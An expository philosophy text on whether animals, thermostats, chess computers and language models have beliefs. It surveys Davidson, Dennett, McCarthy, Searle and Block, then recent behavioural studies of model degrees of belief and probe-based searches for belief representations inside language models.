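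Malcolm had said that a dog can think that the cat is in the oak, but it can't have *the thought* that the cat is in the oak, because that requires being aware of its own awareness. On his view, only having the thought requires language. A dog that finds the oak empty and goes to the maple has changed its mind about where the cat is, but it need not have considered its earlier opinion. An animal can digest food without having the concept of digestion, and critics charge that Davidson confused having beliefs with having the concept of belief.

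Three-year-olds are a problem for Davidson because they talk and have beliefs about where the chocolate is, but most of them fail to predict that Maxi will look in the wrong place. If they fail because they lack the concept of a false belief, then a creature can have beliefs without that concept. Davidson could reply that they have the concept in a weaker sense, since an empty chocolate box surprises them. But infants too young to talk look longer at events they don't expect, so they may also have the concept in this weaker sense.

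Adina Roskies makes a more general objection in *Davidson on Believers*, using evidence from studies of children and animals. She considers several meanings of "concept of belief" and argues that Davidson's argument has a false premise on each of them. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning from one premise to another, and then the conclusion does not follow.

Davidson discussed a harder case, taken from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. He has no language. People watching through one-way mirrors see him heat a piece of shiny metal and hammer it, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again with the same result. He paces about, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and heats the metal again. This time he can hammer it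 into shape.

Weiss thought this would be strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected that Weiss's description begged the question, but agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson's theory implies that he can't have been surprised. It is hard to see how else to describe his state as he sat there, so Davidson needs a strong argument that the concept of belief requires language.

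### Why would the concept of belief need language?

Davidson argued that people who talk to each other certainly have the concept. If Ann says that the coin is in the drawer, a listener who disagrees must be thinking about the same coin and must see that one of them is wrong. Davidson then needed to show that a creature could not get the idea of being wrong in any other way, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

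Instead he offered an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell what direction an object was in but not how far away it was. A second line of sight from another place would fix its position. In the same way, he thought, two creatures who respond to an object and to each other can fix what they are both thinking about, which he called triangulation. But a surveyor can walk to the second place and take both bearings herself. Arthur seems to do something similar when he compares what he expected the metal to do with what it did.

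Davidson never claimed to have a proof. In the introduction to his 2001 collection, he said his case depended partly on what he thought we know about creatures like us. His argument gives a good reason not to attribute finely distinguished beliefs to Malcolm's dog, but not a strong reason to deny that it has beliefs at all.

### The principle of charity

Davidson also connected belief with language through his account of how we find out what people believe. Imagine an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai", an example from Quine. Suppose the interpreter can tell that the man thinks his sentence is true. He thinks so because of what the sentence means and what he believes, but she knows neither. The sentence might mean that there is a rabbit, or that there is a fox, if he has mistaken the rabbit for one. She can make progress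 only by assuming that he is right about what is in front of them. The sentence then probably means that there is a rabbit, and she can check this against what he says later.

Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. An interpreter must find a speaker largely right by her own standards, because she has no others. He says that she should make speakers "right when plausibly possible" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*). He later distinguished two parts of the principle, which Lepore and Ludwig describe in *Davidson*. "Coherence" requires the interpreter to find the speaker's attitudes largely reasonable in relation to each other. "Correspondence" requires her to assume that he is responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances.

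The second requirement allows for mistakes that are easy to make. An interpreter who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus should not assume that the ancient astronomer knew it too. If she had seen only what he saw, she would probably have taken Venus for two stars herself.

Charity is consistent with truth-independence, because truth-independence concerns one belief report at a time. Any one of a person's beliefs may be false, but on Davidson's view most of them can't be false at once. The interpreter may still decide that the man has mistaken a rabbit for a fox. Davidson ruled out large-scale error because he thought mistakes get their content from a background of true beliefs. The astronomer is wrong to think that Hesperus and Phosphorus are two things, but he is right about when and where each appears. If he were wrong about that too, we would have no reason to say that his mistake was about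 Venus.

One objection is that the interpreter may share the speaker's mistakes. If both think that the earth is flat, she will judge him right when he says so. Davidson replied in "Thought and Talk" by imagining an omniscient interpreter. She too would have to find that the speaker mostly agreed with her, and since all her beliefs are true, most of his must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later regretted the example, which had led to misunderstandings.

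The example also assumes that such an interpreter could understand the speaker. A detective with only one witness may have to assume that the witness is honest, but the assumption doesn't make the witness honest. Lepore and Ludwig point out that Davidson treated the interpreter's position as basic, so that whatever she must assume about speakers is part of what it is to be a speaker. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces this view to Davidson's confidence, throughout his work, that we can interpret minds.

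Davidson has a better defence, based on what causes beliefs. He held that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever causes it. If rabbits regularly cause the man to say "Gavagai", it is hard to see how he could be wrong about them every time. The witness's honesty, by contrast, does not depend on anything the detective uses to interpret him. This defence works well for beliefs about rabbits, but less well for beliefs about gods or the origin of the universe, where whole communities may be wrong.

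### What Davidson said about machines

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Davidson's essay "Turing's Test" (1990), reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), simplifies this to a single hidden object, and the interrogator has to decide whether it thinks.

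Davidson accepted that if the object answers in fluent English and seems to know a lot about the world, thought must be responsible for its answers, but he said the thought might be the programmer's. The interrogator can't tell whether the object itself means anything, because she can't see how its words are connected with things. She needs to watch it respond to things that she can perceive too. So while some critics had complained that Turing considered only outward behaviour, Davidson complained that Turing did not let the interrogator see enough of it. He did not say exactly how much like a person the object must be, and thought it best to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child. If thoughtfulness is a matter of degree, it is hard to see why a dog should have none.

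Watching the object for a short time may not be enough. Suppose a computer with a camera says "That's a dog" whenever it is asked and a dog is in view. Davidson, borrowing an argument from Hilary Putnam, imagined a man who has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are different animals. When this man says "dog" he means cogs, so he is mistaken if he calls a dog a "dog". Davidson argued that a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dogs by the word either, because it must have a history of dealing with things in the world to mean or think anything.

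Davidson accepted a strange consequence of this view. If lightning struck a rotten log and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would seem to recognize his friends but would have no thoughts, because it had no history. This is hard to accept, because if the copy walked to Davidson's house, we would naturally explain why in the same way we would for Davidson.

Davidson did not think that being a machine ruled out having beliefs. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, he wrote that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. But he denied that a computer that tells us when Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London knows this itself, since it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Someone could add these facts to its memory, but he thought it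 would need a great many other beliefs and desires to have any belief or desire at all.

A present-day language model can say a great deal about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so this objection has less force against it. Davidson's demand for a history is a bigger obstacle, since a model trained only on text has encountered dogs only through what people have written about them. He required that a thought about squid somehow trace back to real squid, but most people's beliefs about squid also come largely from words and pictures. People, however, have learned many other words by dealing with the things themselves. A model that controls a camera or runs programs and reads the results also deals with some things directly. By Davidson's standard, an interpreter would have to watch how the model learns from those dealings before she could say what it believes.

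## The thermostat, the chess computer and the language model: belief as what predicts behaviour

Davidson thought that a machine would need a great many beliefs before it could have even one. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to attribute beliefs to a machine with only three possible ones. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He attributed to it the goal that the room should be OK and, at any time, one of three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He attributed no other beliefs to it, whether about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs.

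McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he did so partly to provoke. He thought attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict, understand or repair the machine.

Attributing beliefs to thermostats was of some use in McCarthy's own house, which had several. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Both hypotheses attribute false beliefs, so whether such a report is correct does not depend on whether the belief is true. McCarthy required only that we attribute to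 a machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true.

But the reports are not opaque in any interesting way. If the upstairs room is Ann's bedroom, nothing about the thermostat could make it true that it believes the upstairs room is too cold but false that it believes Ann's bedroom is too cold. McCarthy made nearly the same point when he wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

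He also said that the beliefs we attribute to a machine should change in response to observation, include their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. We should attribute no more beliefs than we need to account for the behaviour, so we should attribute none to a stone. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* notes that complexity is not what matters, since it is hard to attribute beliefs to cars even though they are more complex than thermostats.

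### Playing against a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) had already discussed a chess computer, for which talk of beliefs is more useful than it is for a thermostat. He distinguished three ways an opponent could predict the computer's next move, which he called stances.

| Stance | How we predict the move | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Apply the laws of nature to the state of the circuits | When we have the laws or the state wrong |
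| Design | Follow the instructions in the program | When a part breaks down |
| Intentional | Work out the best move, given the computer's goals and information | When a part breaks down or the program plays badly |

The physical stance would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex even for their designers to predict from the design stance. That left the intentional stance, in which an opponent would assume that the computer wanted to win and had certain information about the board, and then work out its most rational move.

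Suppose the computer can look only four moves ahead. You leave a bishop unprotected, knowing that if the computer takes it you can force checkmate in six moves. You predict that it will take the bishop, because it wants to win pieces and has the information that this one is free. That information is wrong, but your prediction depends on the computer having it. Taking the bishop is also walking into your trap, but the computer has a reason for the move only when it is described as taking the bishop, just as the man at the switch had no reason for alerting the prowler. So we need opacity to explain what the chess computer does. Dennett used the failure of substitution to define the idioms that make an explanation intentional.

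In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really had beliefs. He said that a player could call what they attributed to it "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and would make the same predictions. Ten years later, in "True Believers", he wrote that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Interpretationism is the view that having beliefs and desires just is behaving in ways that such attributions predict well. Davidson also held a version of it, but he thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs, which excluded dogs and chess computers.

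### Is the belief in the machine or in the observer?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that Dennett's test makes being an agent seem to depend largely on the observer. Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance works only because it picks up patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. In "True Believers" he imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics. A human listening to a woman's side of a phone call gathers that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and hears her ask him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking billions of particles, and cannot understand how the human did it. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*,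 Dennett says that such patterns hold despite physical variations that might as well be random, so the car still arrives if the husband takes another road or buys a different wine.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more exact. He proposed that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a row of 1,000 lights alternates between on and off, except for ten lights that break the rule. Stating the rule and the ten exceptions is much shorter than giving the state of each light, so the pattern is real even though it is imperfect. On this view, beliefs are part of a short description of what someone does, and the description leaves out some of the behaviour. Dennett called his position "mild realism" in a passage quoted by New Savanna (2015). Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regret having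 called it "instrumentalism".

Two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and Dennett accepted that nothing might then settle which beliefs the system has. McCarthy was less worried about this. He compared finding a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where we can rarely prove that a solution is the only one but almost never find a second unless the message is very short. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he added that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to destroy them by demanding a definition that covers every possible state of the world.

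### Searle's lawn and Block's table

The American philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim about thermostats his favourite exaggeration about computers, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he argued against the claim by saying that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He concluded that a theory that implies thermostats have beliefs must be false, because it fails to draw the distinction it was supposed to explain.

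Searle later distinguished real intentionality from "as if" intentionality. "I am thirsty" literally describes a mental state, while "My lawn is thirsty" only means that the lawn behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty. He argued that if "as if" intentionality were enough for having a mind, everything would have one, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route.

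Interpretationists can answer that we needn't attribute a desire to the water, because gravity predicts its path at least as well. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists like Dennett count something as a believer only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. This excludes thermometers and makes the thermostat at best a borderline case. But the test leaves open who the explanation must be better for, since people still have beliefs even when the Martian predicts their behaviour from physics.

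In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a condition that does not depend on who is predicting. We may explain an animal's behaviour by saying that it wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, because it seeks food in many different ways and no single chemical mechanism covers exactly those cases. One simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so explaining its behaviour by beliefs groups no cases that the mechanism doesn't already group. This seems to be the best reply to Searle about thermostats and lawns, but it does not answer his more basic complaint that a system could pass every test of this kind and still have only "as if" beliefs. Dennett thought there was no further fact about whether such a system really has beliefs.

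Ned Block gave a harder example in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

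Nobody could build this machine, because even if there were only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, conversations of twenty turns. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, because interpretationists are making a claim about what belief is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks behaviour is all there is to belief. Anyone who attributes the beliefs to the programmers, as Davidson did with the missile, concedes that we have to know how the machine works.

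The size of the table still matters when we ask what behaviour is evidence for. A machine small enough to exist can't hold an answer to every possible conversation, so if it converses well about things its makers never anticipated, it must be working out at least some of its answers. This is true of language models, which may have memorized particular stories, such as the one about Maxi's chocolate, but can't have memorized a reply to everything people type.

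### The case for language models

In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask what interpretationism implies about language models. On their definition, something has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. The definition doesn't require a brain or body, so a language model could meet it through what it writes and does.

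Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), but they start from ordinary descriptions of what ChatGPT does rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that we should take these descriptions literally, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that answering a question usually requires knowing something, and that whoever knows something believes it, so a system that answers questions has beliefs. The first step is the weak point, because a railway timetable also answers, in a sense, the question of when the train leaves, but it doesn't know anything. Cappelen and Dever have to show that a model answers in the sense that requires knowledge.

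In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more cautious position. If we had corresponded for years with a pen-pal whose letters were coherent and well informed, we would assume the pen-pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to drop that assumption only because we learned the pen-pal was a machine. They conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models unless we find a special reason not to, but should be much more careful about attributing conscious experience.

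Some philosophers will not accept any argument from behaviour. Representationalism is the view that to have a belief is to have an inner state that carries its content and plays a certain causal role. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) what such states would have to be like:

- They have contents, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied.
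- They cause behaviour and other mental states.
- The generalizations of everyday psychology are mostly true of them, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some artificial agents have beliefs even by this standard. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a program that uses a language model, GPT-3.5, together with a file of English sentences. The program writes what the agent observes into the file and retrieves the sentences relevant to the agent's situation, which the model uses to plan the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and added their suggestions to her plans.

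The sentences in the file seem to meet Fodor's conditions. "The café is closed today" can be true or false. If it is in the file, it can cause the agent to hold the party somewhere else, even if the café is open. The file also makes belief reports about the agent opaque. If it contains "Superman is at the school board meeting" and nothing that links Superman with Clark Kent, an agent that is looking for Clark will have no reason to go there. Philosophers have to infer the difference between Lois Lane's two states of mind, but anyone can open the agent's file and read which name it contains.

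Having a sentence in a file is not enough for belief. Dennett's 1971 example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English, and so does not possess the information in it in the way a believer would. The Smallville agents come closer to believing than the sheik does, because the language model processes the sentences and the agents act accordingly. But much of what makes the sentences count as beliefs is in the model, and so are many beliefs that the file never mentions, such as that guests at a party may want something to eat. The argument works best for what an agent has recently observed or planned, and a representationalist has to look inside the language model for everything else.

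### Shifting answers, roles and an old illusion

A model's answer may change when the question changes slightly, and this is a reason to doubt that the model believes what it says. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer about the bag of popcorn in Ullman's original story, but the wrong one when the bag was transparent in a changed version. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such a model with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will suspect that the student memorized the answers.

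Interpretationists reply that a failure sometimes has an explanation other than a lack of belief. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive words as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. The mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most say two, though they know that Noah built it. We do not conclude that they have no beliefs about Noah. These replies work for isolated mistakes, but if a model's answers changed with every rewording, no belief would predict them, and even an interpretationist would have to say that the model had no beliefs on that subject.

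The British computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors raise a different worry in "Role play with large language models" (2023), where they argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the model says that it has thought of an object and then answers yes or no. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, whereas the model only produced what such a player would say.

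An actor playing Othello raises the same problem for interpretationism. We can predict what he will do on stage by supposing that he believes Desdemona is unfaithful, but he doesn't believe it. Interpretationists can reply that this prediction succeeds only during the play. If the theatre caught fire, the actor would help the woman playing Desdemona to the exit, and we would need his own beliefs to explain why. So to find out whether a language model has beliefs of its own, we should look for belief attributions that still predict its behaviour when its role changes. There may be none, in which case any beliefs belong to the characters.

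Critics also charge that people who attribute beliefs to chatbots are anthropomorphizing them. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum found that people readily attributed understanding to his program ELIZA, which mostly turned their own sentences into questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this general tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They report Cappelen and Dever's reply that the illusion soon wears off with ELIZA but not with a current model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a consistent model might only be producing a stronger illusion.

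The second objection is fair, but it applies to any evidence based on how a conversation feels. Dennett distinguished between crediting a machine or an alien with human feelings and attributing to it only perception, rationality and action. He called the second "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", and we can test it by checking the predictions it leads to. In September 2026, two researchers did this for language models.

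### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number, standing for how strongly a model believes something, could predict its answers to many different questions. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each:

- Given a patient's age, weight, medical history and so on, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
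- Given what one player has seen of a game of Werewolf, is another player secretly a werewolf? (In this game, most players try to identify a hidden werewolf and vote to eliminate it.)
- Given a description of a social science experiment with two conditions, will the average result be higher in the first condition?

For each case they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three, they asked how likely the answer was to be yes, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice between five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these included no further guidance. The rest came in three forms, each with four cut-offs. For the 20% cut-off, they told the model in one prompt to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they offered a bet that won 4 points if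 the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not. In the third, they told the model that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who wanted only to maximize points or minimize harm would say yes to all three whenever the probability was above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that for each case the model has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that z affects its decisions according to a formula:

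logit Pr(act) = a + b logit(z)

Pr(act) is the probability that the model acts, for example by recommending screening. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). It is 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. For a given model and prompt, a and b are fixed and only z changes from patient to patient. The number b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

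Suppose that for some model and prompt, a is 2.77 and b is 2. If z is 0.5 for one patient, logit(z) is 0, so logit Pr(act) is 2.77. The odds are then 16 to 1, and the model recommends screening about 94% of the time. If z is 0.1 for another patient, logit(z) is about −2.20, so logit Pr(act) is 2.77 − 4.39, or −1.62, and the model recommends screening about 16% of the time. At a z of 0.2 the two terms cancel and the chance is 50%, so 20% is this model's cut-off. In general, the cut-off is the z whose logit is −a/b.

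The size of b measures how closely the model's decisions follow its degree of belief. In this table, a varies with b so that the cut-off is always 20%.

| Degree of belief z | Chance of acting if b = 0.2 | If b = 2 | If b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 16% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 94% | Above 99.9% |

Knowing z hardly helps us predict what the model will do when b is 0.2, but when b is 10, the model almost always acts if its degree of belief is above the cut-off and almost never acts if it is below.

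Nobody can observe z directly, so Smolin and Wilder estimated it from the model's answers. They fitted a, b and the other fixed numbers on some of the cases. For each remaining case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. Each answer came from a separate run, so the model could not see its earlier answers and make later ones agree with them.

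They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often, given one patient the model recommended for screening and one it did not, the prediction is higher for the one it recommended. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on all three kinds of problem, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing the model two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

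The best models also did well on harder versions of the test. Smolin and Wilder could fit the formula on two of the three forms of decision and predict the third, or fit it on Werewolf and kidney disease and predict the answers about experiments. One question was usually enough to measure the belief. For the best models, asking for the probability as a number gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that they got from all the other answers.

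Weaker models were more sensitive to wording. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction with a cut-off. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief that affects all its answers, but not act on it in the way the prompt asks. They also note that unwillingness to bet could simply be caution. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models, so the objection about shifting answers is weaker for them than for GPT-3.5.

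### What the number leaves out

The estimate of z comes from the model's statements and choices, not from whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having kidney disease and recommends screening under every instruction. The method will give that patient a high z and predict the recommendations correctly. It treats a false belief like a true one, as an account of belief should. Smolin and Wilder used the true answers only for a separate check on whether the decisions contained information about the patient that z had missed. For capable models, the decisions contained very little such information.

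A system does not need much of a mind to score well, however. A simple risk calculator that works out a probability from the patient's age and medical history, then compares it with a given cut-off, would score almost perfectly on the questions about kidney disease. By Bennett's condition, we would not need to attribute beliefs to it, because one short formula explains all its answers. The case for attributing beliefs is stronger for a model that also judges players in Werewolf and forecasts experiments, since no such formula covers all three tasks. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

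The study covers only yes-or-no questions that a model answers in a single reply. The instructions also supply most of the goals, so the study tests beliefs much more thoroughly than desires. It does not test opacity, because all 16 prompts about a Werewolf player use the same name and so can't show whether the model's belief depends on how it thinks of that player. A test could refer to Jamie by name in some prompts and as "the player who spoke last" in others, in a transcript long enough for a reader to miss that they are the same player. If the model's answers were consistent within each description but differed between the two, we would need two values of z for one player, much as we need two belief reports about Ralph and Ortcutt.

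### Which one is the believer?

A company may run the same trained network in a million conversations at once. In one, a user says that the shop closes at five, and in another a user says that it closes at six. If the believer is the network, it seems to believe both. If each running instance is a separate believer, there is no conflict, but then "the model believes that Paris is in France" has to be about what nearly all the instances believe. David Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman, and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin have all discussed what the believer is. Some of the proposals fall between these two, such as the proposal that the believer is a persona, a character that the network can take up in many conversations and drop in others.

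Smolin and Wilder measured how much an instance's own reasoning affects what it believes. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases of each kind of problem without settling on a number. For every case they collected five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Which piece of reasoning came before the question typically accounted for about half of the variation between answers about the same case. It should have made no difference if all the beliefs came from the network.

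In another experiment with all 16 prompts, they tried to predict a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after another. The predictions were still better than chance, but they were usually better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. So an observer who wants to know whether "the model" thinks Jamie is a werewolf can learn something from any instance, but will usually learn more from the one that is about to vote. The result fits Shanahan's game of twenty questions, where no object was fixed until the model wrote one down.

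Smolin and Wilder did not compare personas, but their method could be used to do so. We could instruct a model to play a trusting villager in some runs and a suspicious one in others, then estimate z for Jamie from the first set of answers and use it to try to predict the second. If predictions worked within each character but not across characters, we would have to name the character as well as the model in our belief reports. If they also worked across characters, the model would be more like the actor, whose own beliefs remain after the play ends.

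## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Smolin and Wilder used what a model writes to estimate how strongly it believes something. A representationalist would also want to know which state inside the model, if any, is the belief. Researchers can inspect every part of a language model, which they cannot do with a brain. The model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates these numbers in a series of layers before it predicts what comes next. Anyone who has the model can record the activations, but cannot tell from them alone what they represent.

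To interpret a language model's activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations for a sentence but not the sentence itself. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

The simplest way to train a probe is to label many sentences as true or false and adjust the probe until its answers match the labels. If it then does well on new sentences, it may be detecting what the model believes. But researchers can only label sentences whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "Paris is in France". Most people believe these sentences, so a probe that detected popular opinion would score just as well. The false sentence "humans use only 10% of their brains" can help rule out popular opinion, because many people believe it.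 But if the model knows the idea is a myth, this sentence can't separate what the model believes from what is true. That requires a sentence the model is wrong about, just as Harman needed a chimpanzee who was wrong about the banana.

A probe might distinguish true statements from false ones without detecting what the model believes, even though its only input is the model's activations. The model might carry information that it never uses, like Dennett's sheik with his English encyclopaedia.

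### A direction that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They used the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, whatever the facts are. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. Their probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher numbers.

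Call the number for the yes statement p⁺ and the number for the no statement p⁻. The method looks for weights that make the sum of two terms, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

- Consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- Confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose the question is whether cats are mammals, and the probe gives 0.9 to yes and 0.2 to no. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller number is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The method then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. The table shows why the loss needs both terms.

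| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe could perfectly satisfy the consistency term by assigning 0.5 to every statement, or the confidence term by assigning 0 to every statement. Even with both terms, the loss does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", since a probe that gave 0.01 to every truth and 0.99 to every falsehood would do as well as one that did the opposite. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading was more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%.

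Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of these sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer over the other, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one to make the models give more wrong answers. This did not work on most models, but the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was therefore not just detecting the answer that the prompt led the model to give.

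### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later wrote the *Standards*, tested both kinds of probe on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They began with a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements about animals, cities and other subjects. These probes did well on subjects they had not been trained on. But the statements contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

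Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should disbelieve that it does not. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, reports that five of the six probes did worse than chance on one set of negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original version of every test sentence, together with hundreds of labelled negations about another subject, but the results were still poor. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they included negations.

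The probes that needed no labels failed differently, reaching a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%, when the minimum was 50%. Some of the more complex ones were detecting whether a sentence contained a negation. If a probe gives 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it, its loss is 0.0001, the same as a nearly perfect truth detector's. But it is right only about half the time, because about half of the sentences without "not" are false. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of each group of statements, but this did not work for these probes.

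Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment shows that a low loss is poor evidence of success. It does not show that the method always fails, since they used simpler sentences than Burns and colleagues and a different model. They also argue that better data would not remove the problem, because many features other than truth satisfy the same constraint. For example, if most people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then most people do not believe the negation. A probe for majority opinion would therefore give the two statements numbers that add up to 1, as it would on any question with a majority view.

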